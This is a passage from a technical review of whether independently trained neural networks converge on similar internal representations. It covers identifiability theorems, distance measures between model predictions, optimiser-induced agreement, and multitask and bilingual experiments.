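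Zhai recommends three ways of combining contexts that are individually too weak or too strong. If all are strong, one can apply them in sequence, such as by cropping a photograph and then changing its colours, which weakens the association. If all are weak, one can train a separate encoder on each context and join their features. If some are weak and others strong, one can pick a context at random for each example or, equivalently, minimise a weighted sum of the losses. The share of any feature that this mixture explains is the weighted average of the shares that the separate contexts explain.

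### Four inputs and two contexts

With this averaging rule, we can work out how added variety affects agreement. We number the cat, horse, bicycle and bus from the toy network 1 to 4 and assume they are equally common.

One context is the label "animal" or "vehicle", which separates {1, 2} from {3, 4}. The label explains all of the variance in the feature (1, 1, −1, −1), which is constant within each group. It explains none of the variance in the feature (1, −1, 1, −1), which averages to zero in both groups.

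The other context is the label "small" or "large", which separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4. This label reverses the shares. The two features are uncorrelated because their products over the four inputs, 1, −1, −1 and 1, sum to zero. Those products also form the only other independent feature with mean zero, and neither label explains any of it.

| Context | Share of (1, 1, −1, −1) | Share of (1, −1, 1, −1) | Share of (1, −1, −1, 1) | Encoder with one feature | Encoder with two features |
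|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Always the same feature | One fixed feature, one arbitrary |
| Small or large | 0 | 1 | 0 | Always the same feature | One fixed feature, one arbitrary |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Any combination of the first two | Always the same plane |
| 60:40 mixture | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Always (1, 1, −1, −1) | Always the same plane |

In the equal mixture, each example is paired with one of the two kinds of label with equal probability. The first two features now have the same explained share, 0.5, and so does every combination of them with variance 1. For example, one encoder might learn (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41), which separates the cat from the bus and puts the horse and bicycle together in the middle. Another might learn (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0), which separates the horse from the bicycle and puts the cat and bus together. Both reach the same loss,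 but they are uncorrelated.

An encoder with two features can represent both properties. Its features may be the two original ones, the two combinations just described, or any other pair of axes, but they always span the same plane. All such encoders are therefore linearly equivalent, and a linear rule can recover both kind and size from any of them.

Added variety therefore makes one-feature encoders agree less and two-feature encoders agree more. If training picks at random among tied solutions, the average canonical correlation between two one-feature encoders falls from 1 when they train on a single context to 0.64 when they train on the equal mixture. For two-feature encoders, it rises from 0.82 to 1.

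The same happens with ten equally common contexts that each reveal a different, unrelated property. Ten features are enough to learn all ten properties, and every encoder with ten features learns the same space. An encoder with five features can learn any five-dimensional part of that space.

This is compatible with the multitask scaling hypothesis, which says that more tasks leave fewer adequate representations. The hypothesis concerns representations that are good enough for all the tasks, and here no single feature is good enough for both kinds of label. When the encoder is too small, all the representations available to training are inadequate, and adding a task may increase their number. More variety should make networks more alike only if they have enough capacity for what the added contexts require.

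Mixing the labels unequally breaks the tie, but the gap may be too small to matter in practice. With a 51:49 mixture and unlimited data, every one-feature encoder learns to separate animals from vehicles. But in a sample of 100 examples, the size labels outnumber the animal-or-vehicle labels nearly 40 per cent of the time, so encoders trained on separate samples would often learn different features.

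A pattern similar to the stable plane with unstable axes appears in *sparse autoencoders*, which decompose a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts. Many individual features rarely reappear across these runs, but the low-dimensional spaces they span do reappear. This is only an analogy, because sparse autoencoders have a different objective.

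### What the theory leaves out

As in nonlinear ICA, the theorems describe an ideal learner that gradient descent only approximates. In the abalone experiment, networks with 128 outputs usually learned fewer than 128 independent features. Zhai worked around this by training networks with 512 outputs and keeping the 128 leading directions.

The bias toward simple functions that Huh and colleagues propose could also break ties. If size is easier to compute from pixels than the difference between animals and vehicles, every one-feature encoder might learn size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts that the starting weights and the regularisation (penalties that favour some solutions over others) decide whether sparse autoencoders agree on single directions within a shared space. Zhai suggests that an architecture's built-in biases act like an additional context mixed with the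 intended one. If so, two architectures trained on the same data would have somewhat different targets.

The spectrum is a property of the true distribution of inputs and contexts, but a network is trained on a finite sample. Zhai derives bounds for finite samples, in which the amount of data needed depends on how smooth the leading functions are. The theory also assumes a fixed distribution of inputs. Two networks trained with the same labels on different collections of photographs can have different leading functions, because the ranking of functions depends on how common each input is.

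Similarity between models trained on different contexts is the hardest to explain. Huh and colleagues found similarities between vision and language models, and Zhai infers that the contexts people commonly use for images and text have similar leading functions. The theorems do not establish this conjecture about the data. It cannot hold for every context, and Zhai gives randomly shuffling an image's pixels as a counterexample. In another counterexample, two encoders with one feature each receive the same four inputs, but one is trained on "animal" or "vehicle" and the other on "small" or "large", and their features are uncorrelated.

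## Why near-equal predictions need not give similar representations

The proof for classifiers and language models requires two networks to give exactly the same probabilities, which separately trained networks never do. Nearly equal predictions may or may not come with nearly linearly equivalent representations, depending on how one measures the difference between the predictions.

The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For an input x and two models p and p′, it is

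KL = Σ p(y | x) · log(p(y | x) / p′(y | x)), with the sum running over all outputs y

averaged over the inputs. It is zero only if the models agree. If p is the true distribution, it equals the amount by which the cross-entropy of p′ exceeds the lowest possible value, so ordinary training pushes it towards zero.

Each term has the weight p(y | x), so disagreement about an output hardly counts when both models give it a tiny probability. But the proof recovers an embedding from unweighted logarithms of probability ratios. Lowering a probability from one in a million to one in a billion changes these logarithms as much as lowering it from one half to one in two thousand.

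### Two networks with swapped clusters

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) used this mismatch to construct pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence but embeddings that are far from linearly equivalent. In the first model, all unembeddings have the same length ρ, and each input's embedding forms a smaller angle with the unembedding of its correct label than with any other. The second model has the same unembeddings but assigns them to different labels. Each embedding moves with its label, keeping its length and its angle to that label's unembedding. As ρ grows with the embeddings held fixed, the correct label's lead in score grows in proportion, so the probabilities of all other labels shrink exponentially, and the KL divergence shrinks with them.

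The toy network A and its version with swapped corners are such a pair if the labels are "cat", "horse", "bicycle" and "bus", and each label's unembedding is c times the position of its photograph. For the cat photograph, network A gives these labels the scores 5c, 3c, −3c and −5c, and the swapped version gives 5c, 3c, −5c and −3c. Here the networks differ only in whether "bicycle" or "bus" gets the higher probability.

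| Scale c | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | log p(bicycle)/p(bus) for the cat, network A | The same, corners swapped | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 | −6 | 0.5 |

The KL divergence falls by a factor of more than a thousand at each step, while the disagreement about the log ratio grows. This doesn't contradict the exact theorem, because the predictions still differ at every finite scale.

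Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more extreme pair. As they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, and the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. They also prove that if every input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have dissimilar representations.

The diversity condition is therefore too weak in practice. It depends on how many outputs a model has, but an output hardly constrains training on inputs where its probability is close to zero. Language models have tens of thousands of outputs, but after many passages only a few of them are plausible.

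Adding a single ambiguous input can separate two networks that would perform almost equally well on any number of clear photographs. Suppose we add a photograph of a cat on a bus, for which "cat" and "bus" should each have a probability of one half. The network with swapped corners can come close to this by placing the photograph between its cat and bus clusters, which are neighbours. In network A, these clusters lie at opposite corners. At any position where the two labels have equal scores, "horse" or "bicycle" scores at least as high, so neither "cat" nor "bus" can have a probability above one quarter.

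### How close trained classifiers come

The CIFAR-10 classifiers that placed trucks next to different classes resemble this construction, since some of their clusters also swapped positions. However, their predictions were not nearly equal. The KL divergence was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, which means that the outputs one model predicts are, on average, about a third as likely under the other. So this pair shows that equally good classifiers can have dissimilar representations, but it doesn't show that classifiers with nearly equal predictions can. These models also had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, which ordinary classifiers don't have to do.

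Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a distance between predictions that does control the representations. Choose a pivot output y₀, and let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, over the inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x). The main part of their *log-likelihood variance distance* is the standard deviation over the inputs of

log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y)

for the output y where it is largest. The full distance also includes the same quantity for the pivot, a version with inputs and outputs exchanged, and a small term that compares ψ with ψ′. Unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. In the simulation with growing ρ, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished.

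If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the M-dimensional representations is provably at most 2Mε, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which gives a bound of 6.2, far above the maximum possible dissimilarity of 1.

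A further experiment suggests that wider networks are more alike. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to label points on a plane by their angle, using 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels and 20 random starts for each setting, and kept those with over 90 per cent accuracy. As they increased the width from 16 to 256 units, the average distance between the networks' predictions fell and their representations became more similar. The task stayed the same, so variety of context cannot explain this trend. The trend may not hold for harder problems. In Zhai and colleagues' abalone experiment, the widest networks were further from the common target because they were harder to train.

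### Matching scores instead of probabilities

In their 2026 follow-up, Nielsen and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the *logit distance*. It is the root mean square distance between the two models' lists of scores, after shifting each list to average zero. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(M·μ)

where d is the logit distance and μ measures how much the first model's scores vary along their least variable direction. Small differences in scores therefore do guarantee nearly linearly equivalent representations, provided that the scores vary enough in every direction.

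A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no output's probability ever falls below some τ > 0. Then

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)²/τ) · KL

With 50,000 outputs, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. The follow-up paper also proves that the dependence on τ cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

The researchers tested the difference by *distillation*, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's predictions. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions, and others minimised the difference between their scores and the teacher's. The table gives averages over five teachers with five students each. For the score-matching students, it shows the version that minimised absolute differences.

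| Data | Accuracy, KL students | Accuracy, score students | Mean canonical correlation with teacher, KL students | The same, score students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 labels | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 labels | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Generated bird images, 33 labels | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

The teachers had also learned to represent attributes of the birds in the images, such as crest colour. A linear rule could read an attribute from a teacher's representation with 92 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 75 per cent for the score students and 6 per cent for the KL students, where guessing would give 3 per cent. A researcher who found a crest-colour direction in the teacher would not find it in a KL student that names the birds just as well.

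Some of the gap may come from poorer optimisation rather than from the effect the theory describes. On the synthetic data and the bird images, the score students ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Matching scores also has a drawback, since a student copies any noise in the teacher's scores for unlikely labels.

Under some other training objectives, small errors have less effect on the representation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method that trains a network to give related inputs similar representations, while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated and of equal variance. It derives a bound for an idealised world with Gaussian hidden variables, assuming the constraint on the coordinates holds exactly. Let ρ be the correlation between the hidden variables of two related inputs and δ the amount by which the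 loss exceeds its optimum. The mean squared distance between the representation and a rotated copy of the hidden variables is then at most D + D², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, the bound is 0.11. Because the loss is a squared distance between representations, it involves no near-zero probabilities, where models could differ greatly with little effect on the loss.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for networks that predict the effects of actions. The error in this bound is proportional to the encoder's excess loss divided by a number that depends on how the actions in the training data were chosen. In this setting, the training data therefore affect both whether two networks agree at the optimum and how quickly their agreement worsens as their excess loss grows.

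### Near-identifiability in earlier layers

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) relax the exact theorem in a different way in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They call agreement between repeated training runs *statistical* identifiability, and agreement with the hidden variables behind the data *structural* identifiability. A model is statistically *ε-near-identifiable* if, for any two of its best solutions f and f′, there is a permitted transformation h such that h(f′(x)) is within a distance ε of f(x) for almost every input x.

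Their main theorem covers intermediate layers, which the softmax theorem does not. Suppose the later layers of a network turned an intermediate representation into outputs without changing any distances. If two such networks had the same outputs, any two inputs would be equally far apart in both intermediate representations. The representations could then differ only by a *rigid* transformation, meaning a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Real layers do distort distances. If they stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the theorem gives

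ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the network. The square root makes this demanding, because a distortion of 1 per cent already gives a factor of 0.14, and one of 10 per cent gives 0.46.

The theorem applies whenever the data determine a model's final outputs, as they do for classifiers, language models and *masked autoencoders*, which learn to fill in missing parts of images. Nelson and colleagues first tested it on pairs of small autoencoders for handwritten digits. They varied the activation function from a straight line, which causes no distortion, to one with a sharp bend. The less the decoder distorted distances, the better a rigid transformation matched the two representations.

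They then compared existing models trained independently on the same data. For each pair, they fitted the best transformation of a given kind between their representations and measured the average remaining distance as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Pair | Reordering units | Rigid, with rescaling | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
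| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

A rigid transformation brings every pair much closer than reordering the units does, so the arrangements have much in common even though individual units don't correspond. Nelson and colleagues call the linear match of the language models excellent, but its error is about three times that of the autoencoders. The errors are also hard to judge without a comparison to unrelated networks. The diameter depends on the most distant inputs, so a few outliers can make all the errors look small.

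Finding these transformations requires the representations of the same inputs in both networks. Nelson and colleagues also tried linear ICA, which looks for independent directions in each network separately. ICA achieved 25 to 59 per cent of the improvement that the rigid transformation made over reordering, so part of the match can be recovered from each network's internal statistics alone.

The two lines of work relax different assumptions. Nielsen and colleagues ask what happens when the predictions are not quite equal. Nelson and colleagues still assume infinite data and perfect optimisation, and ask how well earlier layers match when the outputs match exactly, so their theorem doesn't rule out the counterexample, which concerns models that are only close to the optimum. Both lines of work suggest that scale matters. The counterexample needs unembeddings that grow without limit, and Nielsen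 and colleagues show that a lower bound on the probabilities is equivalent to an upper bound on the lengths of embeddings and unembeddings. Anything in training that keeps these lengths small should make agreement between representations more likely, although the factor of 23 million in the existing proof makes its guarantee very weak.

### The optimiser as a rival explanation

If many different representations are almost equally good, the agreement that researchers measure must depend partly on which solution training finds. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that the optimiser can produce agreement by itself. They study an *embedded deep linear network*,

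f(x) = M_out · W_D ⋯ W₁ · M_in · x

in which training changes only the matrices W₁ to W_D. The fixed invertible matrices M_in and M_out stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and starting weights. They see the same data in different forms, Z_A·x and Z_B·x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible matrices that represent, say, two types of sensor. Both learn to predict the same noisy labels.

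Most of the best solutions have representations that don't match each other. Multiplying the output of any layer by an invertible matrix T, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of T, keeps the network's predictions the same but changes its hidden representation from h to T·h. The stretched version of network A, with a CKA of only 0.47, is an example.

The selection comes from *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which updates the weights in finite steps, each based on a small random sample of the data. To a first approximation, SGD minimises the loss plus a penalty proportional to the average squared length of the gradient. Because the labels are noisy, individual examples have non-zero gradients even at the optimum, so solutions with the same loss can have different penalties.

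For example, suppose a network has one unit per layer and its two weights must satisfy w₂w₁ = 4. At the optimum, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂ and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁, so the penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 17 for the weights (1, 4) and 8 for (2, 2). SGD therefore drifts towards the balanced solution, even though both solutions have equally low loss.

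In larger networks, the same trade-off fixes everything except rotations and overall scale. Ziyin and Chuang prove that every hidden layer of one network then matches every hidden layer of the other, whatever the matrices Z_A and Z_B. They conclude that none of the three mechanisms Huh and colleagues proposed operates in this model. The model has no variety of tasks, and all the solutions represent the same function, so they are equally simple and need the same capacity.

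They also list six ways to break the agreement:

- **Weight decay**, a common penalty on large weights, spreads the correction for Z evenly over the layers. In a two-layer network, a fourfold stretch of one input direction leaves a twofold stretch in the hidden layer.
- **Infinitesimally small steps** remove the gradient penalty, so the result depends on the starting weights.
- **Transformed labels** change the hidden representation, unlike transformed inputs. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on real networks.
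- **Stopping at a saddle point** leaves a network with only part of the solution.
- **Information that only one network receives** can enter its representation.
- **Very sharp solutions**, where the loss rises steeply on all sides, are out of reach for SGD with finite steps.

The theorem explains less than the title suggests. If the labels depend on every direction of the input, all the best solutions of a linear network are linearly equivalent, because each hidden layer is an invertible linear function of x. SGD narrows this linear equivalence to a match up to rotation and scale. It can't correct a nonlinear mismatch like the swapped clusters, which a linear network could not produce. The data also matters, because the proof requires both networks to learn the same labels and the label noise to be independent of the input. The task therefore determines the set of solutions from which the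 optimiser selects. The perfect case is an idealisation, since weight decay is common in practice and Ziyin and Chuang put the CKA of real models at around 0.2.

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) develop the general theory. They prove that, for a wide class of networks, the gradient penalty removes the freedom to rescale or stretch weights, but not the freedom to rotate them. Optimisers such as Adam, which use a different step size for each weight, would remove that freedom too. They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate after 100 passes through the data. The gradients then grew, as expected if the larger steps had been keeping them small.

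Other experiments suggest that small differences early in training can also have lasting effects. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, changed one of them slightly, and trained both on CIFAR-10 with the same data in the same order. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different minima. Reordering the units did not bring these minima together. The same change had much less effect after 0.5 per cent of training. Larger and earlier changes also led to less similar representations in the last block of layers.

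An optimiser that led every network to the same representation would erase such differences. The result shows that SGD does not generally do this for ordinary networks, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which covers only linear ones. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, which agrees with the finding that wide networks make more similar predictions. Removing weight decay also improved stability, as one would expect from Ziyin and Chuang's account, but Kwok and colleagues measured this by the loss between the two minima, not by the representations.

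### What a fuller theory would need

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that identifiability theory cannot explain how real networks behave until it accounts for how they train. Existing theorems describe only the global optimum, so they cannot distinguish fast learning from slow learning, or explain why models with nearly equal loss near the optimum can differ qualitatively. In *grokking*, for example, the training loss levels off long before the network learns a solution that works on new data.

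They call for work on training dynamics, finite samples, data diversity, and the built-in biases of architectures, starting weights and optimisers. They note that almost all existing results assume infinite data, although a finite-sample analysis exists for nonlinear ICA.

The paper points out that "diversity" means different things in theory and in practice. In nonlinear ICA it refers to the variability assumption, but in experiments it often just means the number of tasks, which tends to rise with the amount of data. The paper leaves open whether the number of tasks itself improves a model, or only makes it more likely that the tasks differ in the ways the theory requires. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the number of tasks, their differences and the amount of data separately.

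## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

Park's experiment is the most direct test of whether training on more tasks makes networks more alike. It uses seven geometric tasks, all about the same map of cities.

### Seven tasks about one map

The cities all have more than 100,000 inhabitants and lie on a flat map. The networks are small transformers with six layers of 128 units each. They process each query, including the cities' arbitrary code numbers, one character at a time.

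Park first trained each network on a single task, with three random starts per task. To see how a network represented a city, Park fed it the beginning of a query and recorded the activations at the last digit of the city's code and at the comma after it. The resulting points formed very different shapes.

| Task | Question | Shape formed by the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
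| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of a group of others? | A diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | A sheet, in most runs |
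| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? | None, because training fails |

The general shape for each task was recognisable in all three runs, but the details varied considerably, even between networks that differed only in their random start. Between networks trained on different tasks, CKA at the fifth layer was as low as 0.48. The distance networks resembled the others least, and distance was also the task that later disrupted fine-tuning.

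Park then trained networks on two or three tasks at once and compared only those with no task in common. For example, one network might learn distance and angle, and the other compass and perimeter. Seven tasks allow 105 such comparisons between pairs of tasks and 70 between sets of three. Average CKA rose substantially from one task to two, then levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 but kept rising with the third task in layer 3. The random start also mattered less, and two networks that learned the same pair of tasks from different starts had a CKA of at least 0.89.

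The single-task average leaves out the crossing task, which no network learned when trained on it alone. Including it would have made the rise look larger.

### What the added tasks changed

Better performance probably doesn't explain the rise, because the single-task networks also answered their own questions accurately. Networks that are equally accurate on their training data can still differ greatly. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained transformers on 100 artificial facts and varied how many of ten sentence templates each fact appeared in. All the networks reached perfect accuracy on the combinations of fact and template they had trained on, but in some settings those trained with few templates per fact failed when a known fact appeared in a new template.

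The amount of data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Every network in Park's experiment processed 42 million rows in total, but each task came with its own million rows. A single-task network therefore trained on one million distinct rows 42 times, and a three-task network on three million distinct rows 14 times. Park concludes that the diversity of tasks, and not just the quantity of data, produced the agreement. Testing this would require a single-task network trained on two or three million distinct rows, which the experiment doesn't include.

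A shortage of data still seems unlikely to be the main cause. Each city appears about 400 times on average in a million distance queries, far more often than is needed to locate it. The representations also settled in roughly the first 15 per cent of training, when a single-task network had been trained on each example only about six times.

The tasks are also closely related. A perimeter is a sum of distances, and a compass direction is a coarse angle. As the sets grow, two sets with no task in common become more likely to contain closely related tasks, such as distance in one and perimeter in the other. Networks trained on different tasks therefore may not be learning from very different information.

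The rise in CKA may also be weaker evidence of increased shared information than it appears. In every single-task network except those trained on the crossing task, a linear rule could recover the cities' coordinates almost perfectly. A researcher could therefore have transferred a direction, such as north, between these networks before the second task was added.

CKA can rise without any change in what a network encodes, because it gives more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose two networks share two directions, the map coordinates, and each has two other directions unrelated to anything in the other network. If all four directions have equal variance, CKA is 0.5. If the variance of the coordinates doubles in both networks, CKA rises to 0.8, although a linear rule could still extract exactly the same information from each network.

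Park also trained a network on all seven tasks and plotted its activations along the directions in which they varied most. The world map appeared in the plot without any fitting to the true coordinates, whereas finding it in the single-task networks usually required such fitting. Training on more tasks seems to have made the coordinates more prominent, which matters more for comparing whole representations than for finding the direction that encodes north.

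Adding tasks also makes the whole problem harder, and difficulty may matter more than the number of tasks. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) studies networks that solve the same task with few units to spare. It measures the task's difficulty by m, the fewest nonlinear units a layer needs for the network to reach a given loss. If two networks are linearly equivalent in two successive layers, and the first of these layers has d units, then at least a fraction m/d of that layer's units match one to one, up to scale. For example, if the task requires 80 of the layer's 100 units, at least 80 have a counterpart in the other network.

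The proof relies on the kink in a common type of unit, whose output is zero until its input becomes positive and then rises in a straight line. As in Manring and Huang's theorem about kinked sources, the map between the two networks has to take kinks to kinks. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for such networks, linear equivalence in the last layer implies linear equivalence in the earlier ones. If they are right about the role of difficulty, one hard task could produce as much agreement as several easy ones. But their theorems are about two networks that solve the same task, so they don't explain why networks with different tasks agree.

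Results on the crossing task suggest that adding tasks can also help by changing which representations training can reach, rather than by ruling some out. Networks failed to learn the crossing task alone but learned it when Park paired it with any other task. An adequate representation existed, since coordinates are sufficient for answering crossing questions, but training on the crossing task alone did not find it. Park suspects that the companion task leads the network to form coordinates, which the crossing task can then use.

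All the networks in these comparisons had the same small architecture, and Park notes that a full test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would need different architectures. Real training data also rarely consist of questions with exact answers about a two-dimensional world.

### How many tasks a hidden space needs

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, by Pantelis Vafidis, Aman Bhargava and Antonio Rangel, gives conditions under which the number of tasks needed equals the number of dimensions of the hidden space. The world is a point x* in this space, with D coordinates. A network receives t noisy measurements of the point, scrambled by a function that loses no information, and has to answer N yes-or-no questions. Question i is whether cᵢ·x* is greater than bᵢ. In two dimensions, this means deciding which side of a line the point is on.

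The theorem describes an ideal network, which gives every answer its correct probability. If the measurements are noisy, N is at least D, and the vectors c₁, …, c_N span the space, the network's internal state must encode μ, the best estimate of x* from the measurements.

To see why, let σ be the size of the noise and give each cᵢ length 1. The correct probability of a yes to question i is

Φ((cᵢ·μ − bᵢ)·√t/σ)

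where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Inverting Φ turns the probability into the distance between μ and the line. With D lines pointing in independent directions, these distances determine μ.

For example, suppose there are two dimensions, σ/√t is 0.1, and the two questions are whether each coordinate is positive. If the network answers with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.98, μ is about one standard error from the line where the first coordinate is zero and two from the line where the second is zero, so it is roughly (0.1, 0.2). If both questions had been about the first coordinate, such as whether it exceeds 0 and whether it exceeds 0.2, the answers would have contained no information about the second. Having more tasks is therefore not enough on its own, just as extra outputs did not help a classifier if their unembeddings lay on one line.

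Noise is necessary because without it an observer would be certain of every answer. The probabilities would all be 0 or 1, so they would show which side of each line the point is on but not how far it is from the line.

Networks usually compute such probabilities with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that closely resembles Φ. The sigmoid and Φ nearly cancel, so μ is approximately a linear function of the internal state. Two ideal networks with entirely different questions would then both represent μ linearly, provided each set of questions spans the space. This fits Park's finding that coordinates were linearly readable from networks with different tasks. But the theorem does not limit what else the internal state contains, so it does not imply a high CKA.

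Vafidis and colleagues tested the theorem on transformers and on recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each new measurement. They trained five networks for each combination of N and D. They fitted a linear rule for reading x* from the internal state, using points from three quadrants of the space, and tested it on points from the fourth. For recurrent networks in two dimensions, the rule explained 96 per cent of the variation in the fourth quadrant.

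Recovery was poor when there were fewer tasks than dimensions. Once the number of tasks reached the number of dimensions, recovery was almost perfect in the transformers. In the recurrent networks, it improved abruptly at that point when D was small and more gradually when D was large, which suggests that the theoretical minimum is not always enough in practice. More noise in training could partly make up for fewer tasks. With extra noise, three tasks gave about the same result as twelve.

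These experiments compare each network with the true hidden point rather than with other networks. Two networks that both recover the point must agree on it, but the experiments don't measure how similar the rest of their representations are.

The theorem's tasks are also narrower than Park's. In the theorem, each task is a single question about one fixed line, while each of Park's tasks contains thousands of questions about each city, such as its distance from every other city. The distances to three known cities not on one line are enough to fix a city's position, which would explain why even single-task networks learned the coordinates. The difference also means that CKA levelling off after two tasks doesn't confirm that a two-dimensional world needs exactly two tasks.

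### Nested sets of molecular tasks

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Mol*, looked for the same trend in a more practical setting. Omni-Mol is a language model adapted to chemistry. It reads molecules as strings of symbols and as graphs of atoms, and can learn 15 tasks. To test the multitask scaling hypothesis, Hu and colleagues trained versions on four sets of tasks, each of which contained the one before:

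- **1 task:** predicting the reagents for a reaction
- **2 tasks:** the same, plus describing a molecule in words
- **4 tasks:** the same, plus predicting solvents and catalysts
- **8 tasks:** the same, plus predicting a reaction's products, starting materials and yield, and the properties of molecules

They scored similarity by neighbour overlap, using representations from all layers. Overlap between successive versions rose with the number of tasks. They explain this with the same reasoning as Huh and colleagues.

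Nested task sets are weaker evidence for this explanation than disjoint ones. The versions trained on four and eight tasks have four tasks in common, so they might resemble each other only because they learned from much of the same data. In Park's comparison, no task appears in both sets, so shared tasks cannot explain the agreement.

The choice of tasks adds to the problem. Hu and colleagues mention that solvent and catalyst prediction are subsets of reagent prediction, which all the versions learned. Going from two tasks to four therefore adds little new, so one would expect the representations to change little at that step whether or not variety has an effect.

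They also did not train the versions independently. All versions start from the same pretrained language model and use the same random seed, and training adjusts added components while the model's original weights stay frozen. The result therefore shows how far successive versions diverge from a shared starting point, but not whether networks with different starting points converge.

The comparison with InstructMol, an earlier chemistry model, is more informative. When Hu and colleagues ran the same test on it, overlap fell as they added tasks. InstructMol's gradients also grew during training on many tasks, and its performance on reagent prediction declined with more than eight tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between tasks, which Omni-Mol's architecture reduces by sending different inputs through different parts of the network.

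The task sets were nested in the same way for both designs, so overlap between task sets does not guarantee rising similarity. The opposite trends also fit contexture theory's prediction that extra variety helps only networks with enough capacity for it, if capacity includes the ability to train on all the tasks. However, with one run per setting, the trends could partly reflect chance.

### A second language

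In Park's world, every added task depends on the same two coordinates. Text often varies in a different way. For example, text in a second language describes much of the same world as text in the first, but with its own words and associations between them.

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 language models with 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, and others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. All had the same architecture, vocabulary and training recipe.

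To compare two models, Mukherjee and colleagues found the rotation that best matched the two models' representations of 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts, such as "wedding dress", lay along 50 contrasts, such as white versus red. The score was the average difference between a concept's positions in the two models. As a baseline, they used pairs of English-only models with different random seeds.

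A bilingual model cannot match an English-only model in both the amount of English and the total amount of training, so Mukherjee and colleagues matched one at a time. They also repeated each comparison with the two models trained on separate English documents. The excess in the table is the median over the eight languages.

| Matched quantity | English documents | Difference between seeds | Excess for bilingual models | Excess relative to seeds |
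|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | Separate | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | Separate | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model differed more from its English-only counterpart than English-only models differed from one another on average. The effect was largest in the middle layers and was already present at the first measurement, after 500 training steps. It remained when a more flexible linear map replaced the rotation.

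The second language had a much smaller effect than the random seed. Neighbour overlap also suggests this. Two English-only models differed on about 77 per cent of a concept's 25 nearest neighbours, compared with about 79 per cent for a bilingual and an English-only model. Small models trained on 50 to 100 million tokens can evidently arrange English concepts in many different ways.

The consistency across 32 comparisons is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the baseline for each length of training comes from only three pairs of English-only models. Its standard deviation is 0.18 for the shorter training and 0.30 for the longer. If those pairs happened to be unusually similar, every comparison would show an excess. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model for each bilingual condition, so they could not measure how much bilingual models vary by chance.

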